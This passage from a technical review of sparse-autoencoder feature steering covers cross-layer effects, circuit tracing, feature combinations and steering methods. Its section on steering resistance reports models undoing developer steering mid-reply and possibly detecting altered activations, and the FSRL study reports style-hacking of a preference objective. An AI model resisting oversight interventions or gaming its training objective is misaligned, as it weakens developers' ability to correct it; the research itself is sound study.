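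Clamping a feature to zero changes the model's activations only when the feature is active, so it should have far fewer side effects than the amplification experiments suggest. However, it misses cases where the concept is present but absorption stops the feature from firing.

Whichever remedy a developer uses, someone has to choose which behaviours to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding changes that nobody predicted. It compares the replies of the original and altered models, describes how they differ, and keeps only differences that pass a statistical test corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a search through hundreds of possible differences would report some that arose by chance. The method can find only changes that its prompts bring out, so it could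 have revealed the loss of safety with Goyal and Daumé's vectors only if the prompts had included jailbreaks.

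## How a steered feature acts through later layers

Steering changes the activation at one layer, and every later layer computes something from the changed activation. Most tests of steering look only at the final reply, from which a developer can learn the effect on the tested prompts. To predict the effect on other prompts, the developer needs to know something about how the later layers process the change.

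### What one layer's SAE leaves out

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the steered layer and $u(x)$ what the next layer adds to it. Adding a vector $v$ changes the stream after that next layer by

$$\Delta = v + \big[u(x + v) - u(x)\big]$$

The stream carries $v$ forward unchanged, and the bracketed term is the next layer's response. This response can strengthen the push, change its direction or cancel part of it. Even small responses compound across layers. If each of ten layers cancelled a fifth of the push that reached it, about 11% would remain ($0.8^{10}$). If each added a fifth, the push would grow about sixfold ($1.2^{10}$). An SAE trained at the steered layer contains no information about these responses.

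A steered feature may capture only part of a concept, because a model can build up a concept over several layers, each of which writes a piece of it into the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues give this *cross-layer superposition* as a reason why SAEs trained on one layer at a time can show an incomplete picture. Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream partly to reduce the problem, since the stream accumulates what earlier layers have written, but it can't include what later layers have yet to write. If a developer sets a deception feature to zero halfway through the network, later layers may still add their own parts of the concept or compute it again from other information in the stream.

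SAEs on nearby components capture little of what a layer's SAE misses. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE reconstruction error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it. These outputs explained only 6–10% of the error, depending on the component.

Steering is *compositional across layers* if a developer can predict the effect of steering at one layer from the features at later layers and the links between them. To test this, the developer uses the links to calculate how much each later feature should change, $\widehat{\Delta z}$, then steers the model and records the actual changes, $\Delta z$. If the cosine between the two is near 1, the predicted pattern of changes is right. If $\lVert \Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z} \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta z \rVert^2$ is small, the predicted sizes are right as well. The gradient estimate for small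 pushes needs no features to predict the effect, but it may not hold at the strengths that steering usually needs.

### Matching features between layers

The simplest way to link SAEs at different layers is to look for features that resemble each other. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared the activation levels of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. Some features had near copies in several consecutive layers. One chain of features for panic ran through the first six layers, but the automatic labels changed from "panic and anxiety" to "a sense of urgency or crisis", so a developer reading the labels might not have recognised that the features matched.

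At a strict correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next, and the share reached 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were in the next SAE's reconstruction error and saw no sign of them there. They suggest that these features no longer exist at the next layer, perhaps because they split or merged.

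Some of the links resemble logic gates. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 was active almost only when two features in layer 1 were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, particularly Estonian ones. If that reflects how the model computes the concept, amplifying just one of the two might not activate the Estonia feature. But these links are correlations, and when the team switched features off and measured the change one layer later, the size of the effect was only weakly related to the strength of the correlation.

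Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features by comparing decoder directions, which requires no text. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. For a given feature in a layer's output, the researchers look for the most similar direction in the incoming residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the incoming stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature along. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the layer probably created the feature. Matches in both the incoming stream and either output suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Repeating this from layer to layer produces a *flow graph* of where a feature came from.

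Laptev and colleagues tested the links between features in Gemma 2 2B by removing a feature's closest earlier match and checking whether the feature itself switched off. This worked much better than removing one of the top five matches at random, so similarity does help identify which earlier features cause a later one to activate. Removing one predecessor lowered the feature's activation less when several were active. Partial suppression also had a smaller effect than would be expected if there were only one route, which the researchers take as a sign that information was still arriving by other paths.

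### Steering along a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues then used the flow graphs for steering. They chose ten features about physics, mostly from layers 18 to 24, and traced each back through the model. They tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts when given a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They compared editing the ten original features alone, the matched features at one layer, and the matched features at that layer and all earlier ones. The score was $(1 - b) \times c$, where $b$ measures how much the theme appears and $c$ measures how coherent the text is.

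Edits that used the flow graphs worked better than edits to the original ten features and depended less on choosing the right strength. Spreading the edits over many layers worked better than making them all at one. Laptev and colleagues suggest that this is because a single edit has to be large to remove a concept and takes the activation far from its normal range, whereas several small edits don't. Amplification benefited less. Steering at many layers usually made a topic more prominent, but it could also make the text less coherent.

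The suppression test covered one theme, and the score measured no side effects except incoherence. The flow graphs also gave the developer more features to edit, so some of the gain may have come from covering the concept more fully, regardless of layer. Even so, the result supports the suspicion that suppressing a feature at one layer leaves some of the concept for other layers to pass on. This is a reason to treat single-layer suppression results, including disappointing ones, as a lower limit on what SAEs can do.

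### What matching misses

A flow graph would be a poor basis for predictions if most of the real links were between features with dissimilar directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested this in the small model Pythia 160M. They looked for groups of three features: $s$ in the residual stream after layer 7, $m$ in the MLP output of layer 8, and $t$ in the stream after layer 8. To find candidates, they calculated how much more active $t$ was when $s$ and $m$ occurred together than their separate effects would suggest:

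$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, m] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid m] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

If $t$ averages 1 overall, 2 when $s$ is active, 3 when $m$ is active and 9 when both are, the top line equals 5. The team then removed $m$ from the MLP output on tokens where both $s$ and $m$ were active. They called a link strong if removing $m$ changed $t$ by at least two of $t$'s standard deviations.

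Of about 263,000 candidates, 38,125 had strong links. Where $m$ and $t$ had similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the links were strong. But a search for similar directions would have missed 88% of all strong links, because neither $s$ nor $m$ reached a cosine of 0.7 with $t$. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62%. In the larger Gemma 3 4B, where the team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, a threshold of 0.7 missed 54% of the strong links and a threshold of 0.4 missed 19%. Matching directions may therefore work better in larger models, but one comparison, which also used a different set of SAEs, can't establish that.

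Removing $s$ from the stream also had a large effect on $m$ in most of the top-ranked pairs. Steering a feature can therefore change the next MLP's output and so affect a feature whose direction is very different from the one the developer added. Whether this happens depends on what else is active, which varies by prompt.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the network but not the calculation that turns it into the next one. A *transcoder* approximates the calculation. It has the same two halves as an SAE, but its encoder reads the input of an MLP and its decoder has to produce the MLP's output. The encoder weights $w_t$ of a feature $t$ then specify what it reads from the stream, and the decoder direction $d_s$ of an earlier feature $s$ specifies what that feature writes there. If $s$ has activation level $a_s$, its direct contribution to the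 input of $t$ is

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot w_t)$$

Attention adds further contributions, which are also linear as long as the researcher holds fixed which tokens each token draws information from. A developer can therefore calculate a link from the weights instead of inferring it from correlations.

In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model damaged its predictions more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that transcoders scale less well to larger or more modern models and that one of the implementations contained errors. Later *skip transcoders* add a linear map from input to output, so the sparse features only have to represent what a linear map can't.

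A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on several layers at once, and each of its features has a separate decoder direction for each layer. If a model represents deception along one direction in layer 20 and another in layer 30, a single crosscoder feature can represent both. A developer steering with that feature would then have a matching direction for each layer.

### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

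Anthropic combined the two ideas in the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{\,k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the activation levels of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{\,k \to \ell}$ contains their decoder directions for layer $\ell$.

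*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest had 10 million features for the research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and 30 million for Haiku, with an error of about 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all of the research model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

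The substitute disagrees with the model half the time, so it can't reliably predict the effects of steering. Ameisen and colleagues therefore added the errors back and held the attention patterns fixed for each prompt they studied, so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as the model. They then drew an *attribution graph*, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph predicts what happens if someone changes a feature.

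According to one such graph, when Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features work out the rough size of the answer and others its last digit. When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. This fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about reading too much into the exact digits.

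Their broader measurements also show that the predictions are informative but imprecise. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect that removing the earlier feature had on the later one. They also applied the same change to the model and to the substitute and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 ($1 - 0.8^2$), so the predicted sizes were about right. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could become very wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

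On this evidence, steering is roughly compositional across a few layers and much less so across many. A feature steered halfway through a large model has dozens of layers after it. A developer might be able to use the graph to decide which later features to watch, but can't yet use it to choose a steering strength.

The tests were also easier than real steering because Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed when they changed a feature, whereas a steered production model recomputes them. If a developer steers with a cross-layer feature, adding all its directions while the model runs normally can count the effect twice, because later MLPs respond to the early additions and then receive their own. The team avoided this by fixing MLP outputs within the range of layers they edited.

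A cross-layer transcoder can also produce the right output by a different route than the model does. On a prompt that pairs cities with countries and ends in "Copenhagen", ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. Its sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature is penalised less than seven are. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the model contains that loop, suppressing the Copenhagen features at a single layer could fail because the Denmark features would restore them.

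### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) is the most complete set of these tools outside Anthropic. Besides SAEs, it includes skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Its crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through the network. It includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

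Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train on large models because every feature needs a decoder direction for each later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed by starting from SAEs they had already trained and skipping features that duplicated earlier ones. Their collection includes versions for the chat models, fine-tuned on Gemma's own replies to users' prompts. But a developer who wants to trace a steered feature through every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would have to piece the path together from single-layer tools.

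### When a model resists steering

The effect of steering can also change during a reply, because a language model reads its own output as it generates each new token. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a steered model sometimes stops, says that something has gone wrong and returns to the question while the steering is still on.

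The researchers gave five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each model towards an SAE feature unrelated to the question by adding the feature's direction at every token of the reply. Another language model split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30.

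In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was amplified. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

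Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In about half of those, the last attempt was better than the first, so it recovered in 3.8% of all steered replies. The other four models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, each recovered in under 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering clearly caused the restarts. Llama was also the largest model tested, so its higher recovery rate could be due to its size, its design or its training.

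The model recovered most often at strengths slightly below the tuned level. Weaker steering gave it little to correct, and stronger steering made it produce only repetition.

The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50 of the model's 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33. They chose layer 33 for its clearer examples of recovery, which may come from having more layers left to correct the push. A direction learned at layer 50 may not represent the same concept at layer 33, and choosing the layer for its results probably makes recovery look more common than it would be at other layers. In a second experiment, they made new vectors from activations at the steering layer itself, using the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and the model recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies. With so few replies, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 6.5%, but the effect doesn't seem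 to depend on SAEs or on the mismatch between layers.

### Noticing bad text and resisting the push

A model that restarts its reply might be responding to the altered activations or just to the off-topic text it has already written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic replies from the steered model and had the same model continue them without steering.

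| Condition (Llama 3.3 70B) | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, main test | 7.4% | about 50% |
| Not steered, continuing off-topic text | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Steered, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | about 50% |
| Steered, with 26 features switched off | 5.5% | about 50% |

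Steering made the model less likely to restart and made its corrections worse. Without steering, its corrections nearly always succeeded. Since the model restarted even without steering, the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and no internal warning signal is needed to explain it.

The model's ability to stay on topic after restarting, while still being steered, is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a few sentences of on-topic text are enough to produce this effect, using 447 replies in which the model had recovered. When they steered the model from the start, its text scored 8.7 for relevance. When they first gave it on-topic text of the same length as its own correction, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. The on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

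The other half might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal mechanisms that the restart triggers. Some of it may also be a selection effect, because the 447 replies were included only if their later attempts scored well, while the comparison text wasn't filtered by score. The experiment suggests that the model actively resists the vector but doesn't establish it.

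The team also looked for features involved in restarting. They compared Llama's normal replies with the same replies paired with the wrong questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Clamping all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random features with similar activity did not lower it (4.2%), which suggests that the 26 play a part. But nearly three quarters of the recoveries remained, and the set is mixed. Eight of the features were more active when the reply matched the question, and several labels mention formatting or technical definitions. On 20 new questions, clamping all 26 reduced recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, or about three replies out of 240. Clamping only the eight, or only the other 18, reduced recoveries slightly more than clamping all 26. These features do not look like a self-contained monitoring system that a developer could switch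 off before steering.

McKenzie and colleagues summarise Anthropic's introspection experiments, which Jack Lindsey published in October 2025, as showing that models can sometimes detect that someone has altered their activations, and that this ability increases with scale. A model with this ability could react to steering before writing anything off topic. Llama's restarts don't require the ability, given what happened when the unsteered model continued the same text, but they don't rule it out. The activity of the 26 features in Llama began to change after the model had written the off-topic passage but before the restart appeared in the text.

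### What resistance means for helpful steering

A model's resistance to changes in its activations might protect it from an attacker who tampers with them. Because the model cannot distinguish helpful changes from hostile ones, the same resistance could also weaken a safety measure that a developer wants to last, such as steering the model to be more honest.

The measured rate of resistance was only 3.8%, even though the test conditions favoured resistance. The features were concrete and irrelevant to the question, such as one for Hawaiian holidays. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models have trouble detecting that kind of steering as abnormal. Features for honesty or caution are abstract, and a more honest answer still answers the question, so helpful steering of this kind should meet resistance less often, but the study didn't test any safety-related features.

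There are also reasons to expect more resistance to steering. The count includes only replies where the model said it was starting again, so it misses any quiet drift back to normal behaviour. A broader scoring method meant to catch this drift gave too many false positives to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues also cite Ali and co-authors, who found that contrastive vectors were less effective in larger Llama 2 models. Developers now train many models to reason at length, which often makes them correct themselves mid-answer even without steering.

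Instructions could matter more than any of this. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Developers often give production models standing instructions to stay on task, which might counteract the developers' own steering. Training seems less likely to counteract steering by accident. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not increase the share of restarts that helped.

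Steering that switches on and off may be especially easy to undo. When the unsteered model was given off-topic text and restarted, it repaired the text 95% of the time. If a developer steers only the beginning of a reply, or uses a detector that stops steering partway through, the model may correct the steered part as if it were a mistake. To find out, the developer would have to score the end of long replies separately from the beginning, with the production model's usual instructions in place.

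## Steering many features together

Steering one feature was enough to make Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the demonstration worked better the more the model did so. Honesty and harmlessness, by contrast, probably each involve many features, as Smith and colleagues' search for a harmful-intent feature in Gemma 2 suggested. The right amount of each also depends on the prompt. A model should refuse to help build a bomb and agree to help with a prop knife, but clamping one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made it refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests.

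Researchers have begun to steer sets of features together, sometimes choosing a new set for each prompt. Whether a developer could rely on this depends on how the features' effects combine.

### When separate effects add up

Let $B(S)$ be some measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, when a developer steers the features in the set $S$. Two features $i$ and $j$ are *additive* if steering both has the same effect as the sum of steering each alone:

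$$B(\{i,j\}) - B(\varnothing) = \big[B(\{i\}) - B(\varnothing)\big] + \big[B(\{j\}) - B(\varnothing)\big]$$

Testing features one at a time can miss their combined effect if a later layer responds only above a threshold. Suppose a layer makes the model lie whenever a value it reads from the residual stream exceeds 4. If amplifying either of two features raises the value from 0 to 3, neither has any effect alone, but amplifying both raises it to 6 and the model lies. Similarly, if two active features each contribute 5, removing either one leaves the value at 5 and the model still lies, so a developer who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered.

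If the effects of steering features add, a developer could test 20 features one at a time and calculate the effect of any combination. Otherwise, any of the roughly one million combinations ($2^{20}$) might have an unexpected effect. The estimate for small pushes used earlier in this report is additive, because the gradient's dot product with $d_i + d_j$ is the sum of its dot products with each, but the effects of large pushes are not guaranteed to add.

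### Tests of additivity

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far SAE features depart from additivity. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed 384 different combinations of them and recorded the effect on the model's output. They fitted the best additive formula to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128. Their main measure is the share of the variation that this formula fails to explain:

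$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(B(S) - \hat{B}(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,B(S)}, \qquad \hat{B}(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Removal was nearly additive in later layers. Across three models and six simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, the unexplained share in those layers was 1.5% to 8%. At the earliest layers tested it was 11% to 32%, perhaps because more layers remained to process the change. SAE features were also more additive than other directions. Rotating the 16 vectors within the space they spanned, while keeping their sum the same, raised the unexplained share in all 18 comparisons, in one case from 2% to 12%.

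Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 features for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer, that an earlier study had selected to improve exam answers. They steered the model with 1,024 combinations of these features while it answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The additive formula left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of features cut this to 39% and raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations from 0.59 to 0.78, but it made predictions worse in five of the 14 subjects. The unexplained share also grew unevenly with the number of features in the set, from 26% with six to 79% with twenty.

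The contrast between removal and steering is probably somewhat exaggerated. The removal tests measured the model's preference for one token over another, which changes smoothly, whereas accuracy changes only when a question's top answer does. Some of the 64% may come from borderline questions whose top answer switches easily. Even so, developers care about results like accuracy, and modelling pairs soon becomes impractical because 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

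*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a more drastic example in Gemma 2 2B, using three features related to the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Amplifying one of them alone left answers about soup recipes, car engines and flat tyres intact, but amplifying all three at the same strength broke 58% of those answers. The features' directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the three pushes add up to one that is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long, which should do some extra damage, but random pushes of that length broke only 1.7% of the answers.

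In Qwen3-1.7B, subtracting three features for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder left the layout of a soup recipe in place but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes of similar size. The result does not establish the paper's claim that the model needs at least one of the three features to write meaningful content. The experiment subtracted a fixed amount at every token, but the three features are probably inactive at most tokens in a soup recipe, so there was little to remove.

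Contrastive vectors are also hard to combine. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15%, and often one trait dominated. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that combinations worked when the vectors were nearly perpendicular and became less reliable as they overlapped. The Gemma result shows that combinations can fail even when the directions are perpendicular. Arad and colleagues, who select single features by output score, say that how several features combine is an open challenge.

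### Choosing a fixed set

If features interfere with each other, steering fewer of them may work better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, which tried to make models answer from a passage in the prompt rather than from what they learned in training. An earlier method, SPARE, ranks features by how well their activation predicts which source the model will use, then steers the top ones together, sometimes more than 50 in one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, steering some of these features individually worked better than steering the whole set.

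Their own method steers each candidate separately and records which other features become more active. It keeps the features that become more active when many others are steered, then steers those in the most effective layer and the layers before it. In Gemma, this left eight features. Averaged over three models and two datasets, accuracy rose from 57% with SPARE to 67%, the 18% relative improvement the paper reports. More than half of that gain comes from one case in which SPARE had chosen poor layers. The new method sometimes also has much smaller side effects. On one set of questions that Gemma already answered correctly from the text, SPARE cut accuracy from 100% to 77%, while the eight features cut it only to 99%.

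Liu and colleagues instead improved their sets by adding close neighbours of features that already ranked well. Both results suggest that scoring features separately and picking the highest-scoring ones is a poor way to build a set.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) runs the model on example tasks, ideally about 4,000, and scores each feature by the correlation between its activation while the model writes an answer and whether that answer is right. The main variant takes the most positively correlated feature in each layer and adds its direction at every generated token, at a strength equal to its average activation on successful answers. Another variant keeps only the selected features that improve results when tested.

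In Gemma 2 2B, the main variant raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, compared with 55.8% for fine-tuning and 55.1% for a contrastive vector. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. The best single feature had no effect on HarmBench, so the gain depended on combining features. The HarmBench gain is uncertain because it was measured on 108 examples and varied by about nine points between runs.

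The claim that CorrSteer has half the side effects of fine-tuning is based on the share of changed MMLU answers that went from right to wrong. Cho and colleagues report 21% for CorrSteer (182 of 879) and 41% for fine-tuning (1,108 of 2,724). Fine-tuning turned about six times as many right answers wrong for the same net gain, which is a real advantage for steering. But the measure covers only the task being steered, not unrelated abilities. The contrastive vector also scored 27%, so much of the advantage doesn't depend on an SAE.

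The MMLU gain may not reflect better knowledge either. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, and forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four answer letters raised it to 55.4%. Cho and colleagues reply that 89% of the gain remained after they dropped every feature with a label about formatting. But a feature labelled as medical could still make the model more likely to answer with a letter. Steering with randomly chosen features lowered accuracy to 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the score depends heavily on whether the model gives a valid letter.

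When steering for safety was tested at different strengths, the default setting raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60%, but also raised refusals of safe but alarming ones from 2.4% to 21.9%. In log-odds, the measure used for Phi-3 Mini in the section on side effects, the increase was 0.6 for harmful requests and 2.4 for safe ones. The single feature in Phi-3 Mini distinguished harmful requests from safe ones better, though it was tested on different prompts. At twice the default strength, the model broke down and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Features chosen for school mathematics lowered the average GSM8K score from 54% to 40%, and scores varied enormously between runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this to applying the same steering at every step of a calculation, when different steps need different things.

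### Steering one reasoning strategy at a time

A developer can avoid interactions between features by choosing one at a time from a set. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They chose five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking after a mistake, checking a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis.

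For each strategy, the researchers collected typical keywords and used the logit lens to find features that promote at least two of those keywords, which eliminated more than 99% of the SAE's 65,536 features. They then steered with each of the remaining few dozen on 50 partial solutions and kept the one that most often produced the strategy, as judged by a language model. To steer the model, they add this feature's direction for the next 512 tokens.

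On competition mathematics, text steered with the features showed the intended strategy more clearly than unsteered text in 76% of cases, averaged over two 8-billion-parameter models. The figure was 62% for contrastive vectors and 43% for instructions inserted into the reasoning. On science questions, the three figures were 87%, 72% and 51%. Directly raising the probability of keywords like "wait" reached only 41% on mathematics and 49% on science, so the features do more than insert those words.

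These scores measure whether a strategy appears, not whether it helps. Fang and colleagues also used the features to redirect reasoning that had gone wrong, which raised accuracy by seven points. This is one of the more promising uses of feature steering, because the benefit is clear and the team compared the method with contrastive vectors. However, they never activated two strategies at once, so the results offer little evidence about combinations. A deployed system would also need a way to decide which strategy to use and when.

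### Letting the prompt choose the features

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, automate that decision for general reply quality. DSPA (Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment) uses one SAE in an early layer to read the prompt and another in a late layer to steer the reply. It learns which features to steer from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, as judged by AI. The preparation involves no gradient training, only averages:

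$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} m_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(y_k^+) - \rho_j(y_k^-)\big]$$

Here $m_i(x_k)$ is 1 if prompt feature $i$ is active on an unusually large share of the tokens in prompt $x_k$, and 0 otherwise. The preferred response is $y_k^+$, the rejected one is $y_k^-$, and $\rho_j$ is the share of a response's tokens on which response feature $j$ is active. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that, on prompts with feature $i$, feature $j$ tends to be active on a smaller share of tokens in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

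When a new prompt arrives, DSPA proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds the 32 features active on the most prompt tokens and adds up their rows of $A$.
2. It selects the 16 response features with the lowest totals.
3. At each token of the reply, it lowers whichever of the 16 are active by a fifth of the largest activation at that token, stopping at zero.

DSPA's last step leaves inactive features unchanged, which avoids pushing activations below zero on unrelated text. The table gives scores on MT-Bench (out of 10) and AlpacaEval (percentage of comparisons won), two tests in which language models judge open-ended replies. DPO is a common way to fine-tune a model on preferences.

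| Method (MT-Bench / AlpacaEval) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 / 17.5 | 4.39 / 21.1 | 4.12 / 13.5 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.3 | 5.02 / 20.0 | 4.86 / 17.8 |
| Same SAE features for every prompt | 3.49 / 9.3 | 4.33 / 13.6 | 3.24 / 8.6 |
| Prompting | 3.84 / 15.3 | 4.60 / 22.5 | 3.88 / 11.7 |
| DPO fine-tuning | 4.36 / 15.8 | 5.05 / 17.4 | 5.52 / 24.6 |

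DSPA improved on the starting model in five of six cases. It roughly matched DPO on the Gemma models but did clearly worse than DPO on Qwen. Preparing DSPA on Qwen took about a fifteenth of the time DPO took, and used one graphics processor instead of four. With only 250 preference examples, DSPA scored 4.82 on MT-Bench for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 4.10 for DPO.

The fixed set of features did badly everywhere, which Wedgwood and colleagues take as evidence that steering must depend on the prompt. But their own audit found that, for Gemma 2 9B, every feature DSPA suppressed in the first round of MT-Bench came from a list of 50 that they could rank without looking at the prompt. The choice of 16 from those 50 may matter a great deal, but so may editing only the features already active.

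DSPA changed scores on five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, by less than two points. These small changes are limited evidence that DSPA preserves the model's abilities, because the fixed set also left the scores almost unchanged but lost about half its AlpacaEval wins on the smallest model. Wedgwood and colleagues ran no safety-specific tests.

### A trained controller

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, go further and train a small network to do the steering. In their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), the language model and its SAE stay fixed. An adapter reads the activation $x$ at one layer and outputs an adjustment for each feature:

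$$v = \mathrm{sign}(Wx + b)\,\max\big(|Wx + b| - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

A positive entry of $v$ amplifies a feature, a negative one suppresses it, and the learned thresholds $\tau$ set small adjustments to zero. The method adds the decoder directions, weighted by $v$, to the activation. Training uses SimPO, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with a penalty on the total adjustment. Despite the method's name, the model doesn't learn by trial and error. The preference data again come from UltraFeedback.

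| Measure | 2B: start | 2B: fine-tuned | 2B: FSRL | 9B: start | 9B: fine-tuned | 9B: FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss (lower is better) | 6.99 | 2.19 | 2.58 | 6.09 | 2.74 | 2.46 |
| MMLU | 30.1% | 50.3% | 42.0% | 33.9% | 58.2% | 43.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.8% | 61.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K | 53.5% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| AlpacaEval wins | 8.5% | – | 1.0% | 34.7% | – | 0.2% |

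The adapter met its training objective in both Gemma 2 chat models but made them much worse assistants. The larger model could no longer do school mathematics and won almost no comparisons. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed some features to extreme values because SimPO has no term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They present FSRL as a way to study preference training, not to replace it.

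To see what the adapter relied on, they had a language model sort features by their labels into *alignment* features (ethics, safety, honesty), *style* features (lists, punctuation, markup) and others. They switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 without the alignment adjustments and to 3.21 without the style adjustments, even though the style group had fewer features. In the 2B model, it rose to 2.63 and 5.12 respectively. They conclude that the training objective rewards presentation far more than honesty, and call this *style-hacking*.

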